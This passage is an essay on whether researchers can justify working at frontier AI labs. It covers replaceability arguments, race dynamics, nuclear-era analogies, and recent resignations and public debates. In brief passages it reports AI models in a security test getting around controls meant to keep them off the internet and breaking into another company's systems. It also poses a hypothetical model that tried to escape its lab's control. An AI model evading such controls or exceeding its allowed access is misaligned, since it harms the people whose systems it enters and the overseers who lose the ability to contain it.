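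The excuse that someone else would do the work applies to far too many jobs. Glover notes that somebody will always agree to be a hired killer or chief torturer for the South African police, and few of us would accept the excuse from them. Yet it is hard to say what is wrong with it if, like Glover, you think we should judge acts by their consequences.

The excuse that someone else would do the work differs from the excuse that the outcome was overdetermined, because in an overdetermined outcome more people contribute than are needed, whereas the substitute has contributed nothing. If a scientist develops a nerve gas, he has caused it to exist, and the person who came second for the job has not. So he can't claim that he didn't cause the harm, only that the world is no worse than if the other person had developed the gas.

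Glover doubts that it helps to ask the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that we must first describe the act fully. The scientist claims only that a biologist may make weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. Once we add all such details, Lyons argued, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking what will happen if the scientist does.

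Glover prefers to challenge the claim that refusing makes no difference overall. Someone who refuses can look for more useful research, whereas the substitute probably wouldn't have chosen a job for its usefulness. His refusal may also influence colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against the weapons without being a hypocrite. The substitute, if turned down, would do none of this and would only complain about the shortage of jobs. But Glover concedes that these side effects don't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of other work might do best to accept.

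### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams had already described such a person in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously, which is partly why he wants George to take it.

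Utilitarians hold that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, so they seem to have to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and traces it to what he calls negative responsibility. On the utilitarian view, if I know that a worse outcome will follow unless I act, and I choose not to act, I am responsible for that outcome, even if it consists of something another person decides to do.

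Williams holds that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does. George's opposition to chemical and biological weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. The utilitarian asks him to count it as one satisfaction among many and to drop it when another candidate's eagerness to do the work changes the total. George's actions would then depend on everyone's projects rather than on his own convictions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense.

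Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one himself. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it.

Glover replies that a person who refuses in such cases may be keeping his hands clean while others suffer for it. He would admire a man who could not bring himself to shoot. But if Jim explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity, even by letting nineteen people die whom he could have saved, Glover would think he was valuing his own virtue too highly. Overriding a moral feeling also does not always destroy a person's integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what medicine gains from them, and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated.

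Both men seem to be partly right. If George would slow the weapons down by taking the job, that is a serious reason to take it, and it could be an overwhelming one when human survival is at stake. But Williams explains why George would still be the one making the weapons. George could not tell their victims that his zealous rival was really responsible for the work he did himself.

George's case also differs from most hiring because the older chemist wants him for being less keen than the next candidate, while an AI company picks the people it expects to do the job better. A researcher who beat four hundred applicants can hardly claim that any of them would have done exactly the same work. She could deliberately work slowly, but Glover warns that someone who works just hard enough to avoid dismissal must constantly deceive others, and that it is difficult to confine dishonesty to one part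 of a life.

### How many jobs disappear when one person leaves?

Whether someone else would do the work is partly a question for labor economics. When a worker leaves an occupation, employers raise pay a little to fill the vacancy. The higher pay attracts some new people, but it also leads employers to manage with slightly fewer staff, so on average each worker who leaves is replaced by less than one new worker.

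How the vacancy divides depends on two elasticities. Let d be the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1 percent, and s the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. The first is the size of the demand elasticity and the second is the supply elasticity. Then:

1. One person leaves an occupation of N people, and pay rises by p percent.
2. Employers cut d × p percent of the N jobs.
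3. The higher pay attracts new workers equal to s × p percent of N.
4. Pay stops rising when the cuts and the new workers together account for the one vacancy.
5. The share of the vacancy that disappears is therefore d × p out of (d + s) × p, and p cancels out.

fall in employment = d / (d + s)

Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, the elasticity of labor demand (d) is 0.5 and the elasticity of labor supply (s) is 2. If one person leaves, the occupation loses 0.1 percent of its workforce, and pay has to rise by 0.1 / (0.5 + 2), or 0.04 percent. Employers then cut 0.02 percent of the jobs, or 0.2 of a job, and new workers fill the other 0.8. On average, five people would have to leave for the occupation to shrink by one.

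So even in an ordinary market the excuse is usually an exaggeration. In this job, someone else would do only four-fifths of the work. The formula also counts people without adjusting for how productive they are. If the substitutes do only 70 percent as much as the person who left, the loss is 0.2 plus 30 percent of 0.8, or 0.44 of her work.

### Researchers who are hard to find

Few people can do frontier research, and training more takes years, so higher pay attracts hardly anyone new for a while. If the elasticity of demand for researchers (d) stays at 0.5 and the elasticity of supply (s) falls to 0.1, each departure removes 0.83 of a job.

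In its early days, the careers charity 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero because someone else would do the work, and it used this as a partial defense of taking potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Benjamin Todd (2015) called that presentation misleadingly simple. He wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, it often stays empty because there is no suitable substitute. An earlier 80,000 Hours analysis, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, had warned that the supply-and-demand model may not suit highly specialized work. Some employers hire everyone who meets their standard, so one more good candidate means nearly one more job filled.

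Evidence from the AI industry also suggests that skilled researchers are hard to replace. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) describes an acute shortage of specialized AI skills, which only about 1 percent of the workforce has, and rising pay for them. Far fewer people can design and train frontier models. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), companies have offered the most sought-after of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. The shortage affects safety work too. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) reports that few organizations outside a handful of frontier labs and academic groups can do difficult alignment work at production speed, and it looks for capable people among 3 million consultants.

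Pay this high suggests that frontier researchers are scarce. Boehm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique explain that when demand for an occupation grows, the elasticity of supply determines how much wages rise and how much employment rises. If frontier researchers were easy to find, companies would have hired more of them without offering anyone a fortune. An employer that pays one person $200 million presumably doesn't believe that the next candidate would do as well for $1 million.

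But even when researchers are scarce, a departure may not slow the industry much. If a company will pay almost anything to keep a team at full strength, d is low as well as s. If both are 0.1, a departure reduces employment by half a job. The company may also fill the gap by poaching from a rival, which moves the loss to the rival. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), which follows moves between listed firms in three markets, finds growing concentration. If the strongest employers attract most of the talent, a leader that loses someone may recover quickly while a smaller competitor is left short of researchers.

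Most people in the industry are not among the few top researchers, whom *AI Sovereignty* calls the tip of a very large pyramid. A company can replace an accountant or a data-center technician much more easily. Over the next few years, a company's own models may take over more of the research, which would make everyone more replaceable. But a researcher who spent those years building the models could not fairly use them as an excuse.

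### When a whole company uses the excuse

A frontier lab may make the same argument, saying that if it stopped, a less careful rival would build the dangerous system first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, just before he started work at Anthropic. He thinks this is the only kind of reason that could currently justify trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and holds that its medical and economic benefits don't yet justify that risk. He also recognizes that people can abuse the argument, for example by saying that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action."

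Critics often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race, and that higher numbers are better for the company that gets them:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 3 for each | 0 for us, 4 for the rival |
| **We race** | 4 for us, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If the rival pauses, we get 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, we get 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. So we do better by racing in either case. The rival can reason the same way, and both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

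Critics therefore reply that each company says the other would race regardless, but the other is racing for the same reason. George's rival would have wanted the job whatever George thought, whereas two companies that both rely on the excuse make it true for each other. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover, describes a related worry in his essay that if people generally believed a wrong is permissible when it makes no difference, they would use the idea to rationalize terrible behavior. Glover answers that a consequentialist can act on such reasoning discreetly, provided that few people do. At frontier labs, people use it openly. Jacob Coxon said as he was leaving Anthropic that his colleagues carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster.

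The table may even make racing look more reasonable than it is. It gives a company 4 for winning alone and 3 for a joint pause, which makes sense if the prize is a market. But if winning carries a serious chance of killing everybody, including the winners, a company should prefer the joint pause. With the 3s and 4s swapped, neither company has a reason to race unless it expects the other to. Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if everyone delayed superintelligence by at least a few years. If he is right, the companies are racing because they don't trust each other, and an agreement that each could verify might be enough to stop them.

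Many of the people involved say they want something like this. The journalist Derek Thompson reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that more than 1,000 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human control. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. Thompson complains that most of them then went back to work on more powerful AI. Signing a letter takes little effort, so it doesn't prove that they would all honor a pause. Still, a researcher at one of these companies can't simply assume that the leaders of the others are determined to race.

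### Rivals who would race regardless

If companies do reason alike, one company's decision to pause might end the race. Suppose two companies decide in such similar ways that they nearly always make the same choice. When one decides to pause, it can expect the other to be pausing too, even if they never communicate. On some theories of rational choice, each should therefore follow the policy it wants both to follow.

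Carlsmith answers that this works only among companies whose decisions are correlated, and the race includes some whose decisions are not. Some developers, and some who might join them, profess values and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on the reasoning that would lead a cautious company to stop, so its stopping is no sign that they will stop and gives them no reason to. He concludes that the argument from policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to shut down unilaterally. Glover similarly worried that a country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed if no other country followed.

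This is a good point, but it supports less than companies often want it to. An uncooperative rival matters only if it could finish first. If the most reckless developer is two years behind, a careful company could slow down a great deal without being overtaken. The excuse might then justify staying ahead, but not going as fast as possible.

Staying in the race may also make it more dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful company would run a 10 percent risk of extinction if it won, and a reckless one would run a 20 percent risk. If the careful company quits, the reckless one wins and the risk is 20 percent. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, the average risk is 15 percent. But if the closer contest makes both companies cut corners, adding 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the average rises to 21 percent, slightly worse than if the careful company had quit.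 The company's case for staying depends on how much its presence speeds up the others, and it is badly placed to judge that impartially.

Carlsmith says the race has a clear solution in principle, which is to use coordination and enforcement to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely. Enforcement would restrain developers who wouldn't follow a good example. A company that is really racing because those developers are reckless should therefore want rules that bind them. If it lobbies against such rules, we have grounds to doubt that their recklessness was ever its reason for racing. Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own.

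### The bomb builders' reasons

The physicists who built the atomic bomb gave very similar reasons. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, went through Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to find out why people built something they knew to be so dangerous. He lists four reasons that he also hears, in some form, from AI developers and commentators: discoveries are inevitable, the enemy will build it, the weapon is a mark of national power, and nobody quite believes the worst can happen.

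The second was the fear that moved Joseph Rotblat. Tallarita finds it in a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Britain in 1940. They wrote that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they added that Germany might be developing one, that no effective shelter was possible on a large scale, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. A year later James Chadwick concluded that some country was bound to build the bomb. He started taking sleeping pills, and said in 1969 that he had taken them every night since.

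Tallarita infers that people will very probably build superintelligence too, if it is possible. That may be right, but it is a weak excuse for any particular builder, because we still don't know who will build it, or when. The bomb builders were also wrong about Germany. They had reasonably feared a German bomb, but in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on one. The project they had started out of that fear was also helping the Soviet Union catch up, because Klaus Fuchs was passing its secrets to the Soviets.

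Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and the analogy does fail on deterrence. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb because it could deter someone else who had one. If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, a second such AI doesn't protect anyone from the first. Building it first helps only if the builder can control it and the rival could not. A company that uses this excuse needs evidence of both, not just a low opinion of its competitors.

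### What the excuse can establish

Suppose a training researcher is right that four-fifths of her work would get done without her. She then adds only a fifth of the harm she seemed to add, and it is fair to consider this when judging her. But, as with a small share of the risk, she has to discount the good she does by the same proportion, so being replaceable gives her no reason to prefer this job to a harmless one. It also means the project would lose little if she left.

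Her refusal could influence other people in a way that her work would not. Williams thought that George's decision would hardly influence anybody, because George was too obscure and other people had made up their minds. That is probably true of most researchers, but it was not true of Coxon, whose resignation post received more than 100 million views within a day, according to Thompson. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence help to create "a climate where social pressures are less", and they can also start what he calls a spiral, in which each refusal makes the next one easier. A company can fill one vacancy from its list of applicants, but if enough potential applicants start to have doubts, fewer of them will apply.

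The excuse is weakest as an argument that the researcher is not a participant. Under both Kutz's theory and Lepora and Goodin's, a person who does the work has taken part in it, even if someone else would have replaced her. Say a reserve airman was waiting on the ground during the bombing of Dresden, ready to fly if anyone fell ill. Under Kutz's theory, the man who flew is accountable for the raid and the reserve is not, even though the reserve would have dropped the same bombs. Under Lepora and Goodin's, the man who flew made a less central contribution because he had a ready substitute, which reduces his blame but does not remove it.

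A researcher could better defend herself by showing how she differs from her likely replacement. George could truthfully say that the weapons came more slowly because he was there. To make a similar claim, she would have to name something that went differently because she had the job, such as a training run she delayed or a failed safety test she refused to let anyone ignore.

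## Can staying inside a dangerous project be justified?

People who stay in a project they think is dangerous usually say that they can do more good inside it than outside. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains when this is likely to be true. Unhappy members of an organization can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to change it, which he calls voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which allows more time for voice to work.

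Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave, so someone who would never resign has little leverage. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organization loses its best critics. Albert Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched and public money covered the losses. Similarly, if the researchers who worry most about extinction all resign, people who worry less will train the models.

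Leaving an organization also protects a person less when its product affects everyone. A customer who stops buying from a bad baker no longer eats his bread, but a researcher who quits an AI company can still be killed by its models. Hirschman saw that this gives people a stronger reason to stay as things get worse, because a more dangerous organization seems to need its sensible members more. He partly approved, because he thought that in a world with nuclear weapons it might be useful to have some enlightened officials who were too spineless to resign early and would still be in office when the crisis came. But someone who treats every piece of bad news as another reason to stay will never be persuaded by the news to leave.

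He also described how officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed became the official dissenters. Their colleagues let them speak at meetings, knew in advance what they would say, and carried on with the war. This let the dissenters feel they had done their duty and everyone else feel they had heard both sides. A safety team risks falling into the same role if its company always expects it to object.

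### The lesser evil

After the Second World War, many Germans who had served the Nazi state said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Germany in 1933, criticized this defense in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). She observed that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil, and she thought that governments use such choices to accustom people to evil in general. The persecution of the Jews advanced in steps, and at each step people cooperated because refusing would supposedly make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

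Arendt allowed that the defense of staying inside would have been a good one if the people who stayed had overthrown Hitler early on, or even tried to. So she objected to people who kept their positions and then did little with them.

Frontier labs are not the Third Reich, and most of their staff are trying to make something useful. But a project can become more dangerous through steps that each look reasonable. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors in Anthropic got the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it now does. He distinguishes breaking a promise from being sincerely reluctant and later giving way, and thinks Anthropic did take costly steps to hold back for a time. Even if the reluctance was sincere, someone who joined because of it now works for a company that no longer holds back.

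### Complicit and justified

Lepora and Goodin think complicity can be the right choice, but the person still has to admit that she is contributing to a wrong. That requirement addresses Arendt's worry that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget they chose an evil. Lepora's former employer, Médecins Sans Frontières, faced such a choice in 1994, when organizers of the Rwandan genocide controlled refugee camps in Zaire and profited from the aid. The French section pulled out late that year. Other sections stayed into 1995, because children and other people who had killed nobody still needed doctors.

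In *The Tortured Patient* (2011), Lepora and the bioethicist Joseph Millum consider a case in which jailers want a doctor to treat a prisoner they have tortured. If she treats him, they may torture him again once he recovers, but if she refuses, she abandons her patient. Lepora and Millum conclude that complicity is sometimes right in such cases, depending on the likely consequences, what the patient wants and how much the doctor contributes to the torture.

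A doctor who reasons like this still has to keep her contribution as small as she can and keep looking for a way out. She would have no reason to do either if she thought that choosing the lesser evil made her innocent. The prisoner can also tell her whether he wants to be treated, whereas nobody has asked the eight billion people whom AI companies may be endangering whether they want the safety researchers to stay.

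### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 even though he put the risk at 10 percent or more. He wrote that the company could play an important role in human extinction, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly. His job was to help write the document that describes how Claude, the company's AI, should think and behave. He conceded that most of the danger probably comes from models that don't follow such a document, but he thought its contents could still matter in ways that are hard to foresee.

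Carlsmith goes through the objections to taking the job and answers each of them:

| Objection | His answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic does more harm than good, because it speeds up the race and builds dangerous models. | It probably does more good, though he is less sure than he would like. Even if it doesn't, his own work there could. |
| The priority is to restrain AI development, and people can do that better from outside. | Safety research matters too, since many kinds of pause are meant to buy time for it. Companies can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. |
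| Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. | This is a real cost, and he mostly just accepts it. |
| He won't be able to speak freely. | He needs approval only for writing about his work at the company. If he can't write as he wants, he will have a strong reason to leave. |
| The company will change his views. | He published his main views before joining and will stay in touch with people who disagree. He won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues. |
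| His salary and shares will bias him. | He will try to arrange his life so that he can afford to leave and can afford to see the shares fall. |
| His joining will lead people to trust the company too much. | He wrote the post partly to prevent this, and says where he disagrees with the company. |

Most of the other answers depend on the first, which is based on the good things that a frontier lab is well placed to do, such as studying frightening behavior in its own models, setting good industry standards and pushing for the right regulation. Carlsmith feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that one should also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which makes the comparison much harder.

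He also says he is wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling commercial cost. This is a large concession, because the actions that might matter most in an emergency, dropping out of the race or holding back a finished model, could cost billions, while publishing research on a model's bad behavior is fairly cheap.

His fallback is that someone can do good at an organization that does harm, as the doctors in Zaire did. But he also says that a person should by default expect to strengthen whatever the organization is already doing. Someone who relies on the fallback therefore needs to point to facts about her own job that make it an exception.

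One reader commented that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that he work toward an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the same considerations differently. The treaty suggestion is the more interesting criticism because it compares the job with the best thing he could do elsewhere. Staying has to be better than that alternative, not just better than doing nothing. Carlsmith accepts this and says that finding better work elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave.

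### The case against safety staff

Safety researchers can make a project more dangerous without working on its capabilities. If they make a model more reliable, the company can sell it sooner and spend the revenue on the next one. On the earlier assumption that an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each day of preparation lost adds about 0.0027 points. A safety researcher who causes a dangerous model to arrive five days sooner therefore has to reduce the risk by more than 0.014 points in other ways for her work to lower the risk overall.

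Amodei seems to think time is worth more than that. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" if people used it to advance alignment. If two years would halve a 10 percent risk, each extra day lowers it by 0.0068 percentage points, and the same researcher has to make up 0.034 points. She could easily do that by finding a method that made every later model safer, but a researcher who mostly fixes minor faults before each release might not.

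A researcher's presence also makes the company look better. Politicians who can't judge the technology may find it reassuring that thoughtful people work there, even if those people are alarmed. Carlsmith grants that people can infer something from his choice to work at Anthropic, since he feels more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors.

Researchers who stay also lose independence. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an outside organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to report near misses and submit to independent assessment, which a company's own employees can hardly provide.

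Benton sympathizes with those he left behind, writing that many of them want to do what is right but feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. His own move suggests another option, because he left the company but kept working on the problem. But METR could not hire everyone who might want to do the same, and outside assessors need companies to give them access.

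### Jacob Coxon resigns

Coxon was 27 when he announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of September 8, 2026, and said he was leaving the AI industry. He criticized his two employers for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff had internalized them, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

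According to Hall, a break-in that July helped prompt Coxon to speak. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Coxon stressed that the problem was broader than one incident. Forlini (2026) complained that he failed to say what anyone should do about it. That isn't quite fair, since Coxon's sixth post suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, though an ordinary reader can't impose one.

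He left Anthropic after four months, and employees received their shares only after six, so he got none, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He could therefore say that he no longer gained anything by talking up Anthropic's value, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares would probably fall if governments adopted the ban he suggested, so they gave him no motive to exaggerate the danger.

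Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would force people to cut corners. He thought that colleagues sometimes justified pushing ahead with what might be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. His resignation is good evidence of what his colleagues believed and the pressure they were under, but not of a particular safety lapse, since he didn't allege one. As a newcomer who worked on training, he might also have missed one. According to paddo, some critics say he had been there for just six weeks.

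Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed in his job, and wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Neither man disputed the facts. Stanciuc thinks Coxon and Hubinger differ only over whether fear of a worse competitor is a good enough reason to keep working.

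Their replies probably did a lot to spread Coxon's warning. By September 13 his first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar message, had reached 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to the people inside who confirmed what Coxon said. This would fit Hirschman's theory, since one person's exit and other people's voice reached an audience that neither might have reached alone. But Coxon also had other advantages, since the Hugging Face break-in was recent and the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before he posted.

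Dario Amodei responded within days, publishing the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. Soon afterward he told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) calls the essay a real reversal, because Amodei still considers a famous 2023 call for a pause premature. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI systems are now helping to build their successors and because a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face. He does not say that Coxon persuaded him, and he may have started the essay earlier, since four days is not long to write a major one.

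He also proposed something milder than Coxon had. His kind of pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as paddo quotes him. Under his proposal, Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Coxon had written that a private company should not be making such decisions at all.

### Bengio asks the others to leave

A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, says he is not judging people who stay, and admits that he too once believed what he needed to believe to carry on with his research. He also grants that there are real reasons to stay. The main one is that employees have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to bring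 about change.

But he thinks the safety work at these companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects both the argument that America must build such AI before China does and each company's belief that only it can be trusted to go first. He says none of them is prepared to build it safely. If he is right, it matters much less who wins, and a researcher can't justify staying just by pointing to a worse competitor.

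He quotes Coxon, who told *Time* that the colleagues who stayed had accepted that the race was happening and kept their heads down, trying to make their own work as safe as possible even if they thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control. Such people have chosen neither exit nor voice. They have not left, and they have stopped trying to change what the company does, though they may still make their own small part of a model safer.

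Researchers who leave could work at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit Bengio founded, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. This makes his request easier to accept, since he isn't asking anyone to give up AI research, but it also means he is recruiting for his own organization.

### Keeping the careful companies ahead

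At the end of October the blogger Scott Alexander took issue with a broader version of this advice. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, uses the initials for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried people and companies should stop at once whatever anybody else does. He would prefer a global pause. If nobody can get one, his backup plan works like this:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
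2. Once they are close to superintelligence, they agree to stop for as long as their joint lead lasts. If they are six months ahead, they stop for six months.
3. They spend that time on alignment research, with the help of very advanced AI.
4. They release their system at the last moment before a reckless rival catches up.

The backup plan needs careful companies to be in the lead and to have good alignment teams. If everyone who fears extinction quits, those companies will have neither the lead nor good alignment teams, and the world will lose its backup plan in exchange for what Alexander considers a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause.

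The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied two days later that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) also holds that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation got attention, but it is less clear whether it made anyone safer.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares Alexander's backup plan with the openly domineering plans of people who want America to win the race. He finds the tone very different but the actions much the same, since in both plans the good people build dangerous AI as fast as they can. Alexander answered that his first choice had always been a general pause, and his second a pause among the careful companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepted that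 those companies might fail to agree to pause.

That risk seems to be the central problem. Until the second step, a careful company following the plan looks the same as one that is just racing. The plan works only if the company stops when it has the most to gain by carrying on, and Carlsmith warned against relying on that sort of sacrifice. Arendt's observation also applies, because a company that has spent years racing for a good reason may have got used to it.

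*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that a company could pause its capability research, move those staff to alignment or product work, and resume training if nobody else followed. Irving admits that the company would struggle to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following. But a trial pause would show early on whether the company was able to stop, and it would give employees something definite to ask for. It would also let training researchers stop doing the most dangerous work without losing their jobs.

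### Have insiders changed decisions?

Employees have changed their companies' decisions from inside, though seldom alone. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analyzed drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving more openly in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days.

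So the staff of a frontier lab can overrule its board if nearly all of them are willing to leave. In that case they used their power to bring back a chief executive whom the directors no longer trusted, so influential employees are not necessarily cautious.

Evidence that insiders have slowed AI down is weaker. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated what their models had done in the security tests. Nolan writes that they did so partly in response to growing concern, including the open letter that employees of frontier labs had signed in July, but the break-ins alone might have led them to pause. She also reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The Franck Report is a warning that insiders' arguments can come too late, since seven well-informed insiders argued carefully against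 a decision that the government had already made.

### Conditions for staying

The theories and the cases suggest five conditions that a researcher could check for herself.

A researcher who justifies staying by what she can change should be able to name a decision that went differently because of her. Being invited to the meeting isn't enough, since Johnson's dissenters were invited and still had no real influence.

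A researcher who stays should be free to speak. Her presence reassures outsiders, so they need to be able to find out what she thinks. The best evidence that she is free to speak is that she has already said something in public that the company would have preferred her not to say, and has kept her job.

A researcher who stays should decide in advance what event would make her leave. Bad news makes staying feel more important, so she can't rely on her judgment at the time. She should choose an event she could not fail to notice, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular safety test, and tell a friend outside the company what it is. Even Joseph Rotblat, who had a clear condition for leaving the Manhattan Project, worked on it for most of a year after he began to suspect that Germany had no bomb.

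She should limit her financial ties, because a threat to resign is empty if she can't afford to carry it out. Limiting them had become harder by September 2026, when Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Carlsmith points out that someone with influence over safety decisions can directly affect the value of her own shares.

Finally, she should not work on the dangerous core, the research that makes the models more capable. Lepora and Goodin would say that this work contributes most to the wrong and so needs the most good to outweigh it. Better training methods help the careful companies stay ahead, so Alexander's plan seems to excuse the work. But a lead only helps if the company later stops, and an ordinary training researcher can't make it stop. A chief scientist who could halt a training run might have a better excuse.

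The public statements of Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith allow a rough comparison:

| Condition | Coxon, before he resigned | Hubinger | Carlsmith, on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real influence | No sign of any over company policy | Likely, as he leads alignment science, but his reply to Coxon gave no example | Some say in how Claude should behave |
| Freedom to speak | Unclear, as he made his charges on leaving | Clearly shown | Agreed in advance |
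| Point for leaving | None announced beforehand | None given in his reply | Only in part |
| Limited financial ties | Shares in OpenAI, and Anthropic shares on the way | Not stated | Intends to stay able to leave, but already owns AI stocks |
| No work on the core | Not met | Largely met | Largely met |

Coxon had a weak case for staying in that job, because it involved the most dangerous kind of work and he had no evident way to change what the company did with it. He could perhaps have asked to move to a safety team, but he gave up little influence by leaving. It doesn't follow that Hubinger should have left too, because Hubinger does different work and has more say.

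Hubinger meets the condition about speech unusually well. He said publicly that his employer had no plan for the problem he is in charge of, and he remained in charge of it. But he didn't say in his reply what would make him leave. It would be useful to know, since a risk above 10 percent and the lack of a plan are apparently not enough.

Carlsmith has said he would leave Anthropic if he lost the freedom to write as he wants. That condition would protect his independence, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the company becomes. He also wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. He could turn this concern into a second condition for leaving by writing down now what would convince him that Anthropic should drop out, and how many weeks he would then give it to do so.

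## Do ignorance, self-deception and fascination excuse a builder?

A researcher can apply those conditions only if she judges her own situation honestly, and people who love their work or earn a lot from it may not. Suppose a frontier lab tests a new model, finds that it tried to escape the lab's control, and posts a report on an internal server. Four researchers who train the lab's models carry on as before. Anna has never heard of the report. Ben has heard that the results were bad and decides not to open it. Clara reads it, searches for a flaw in the test until she finds one, and concludes that the results mean nothing. Dan reads it and believes it, but goes back to an absorbing problem and hardly thinks about the report again.

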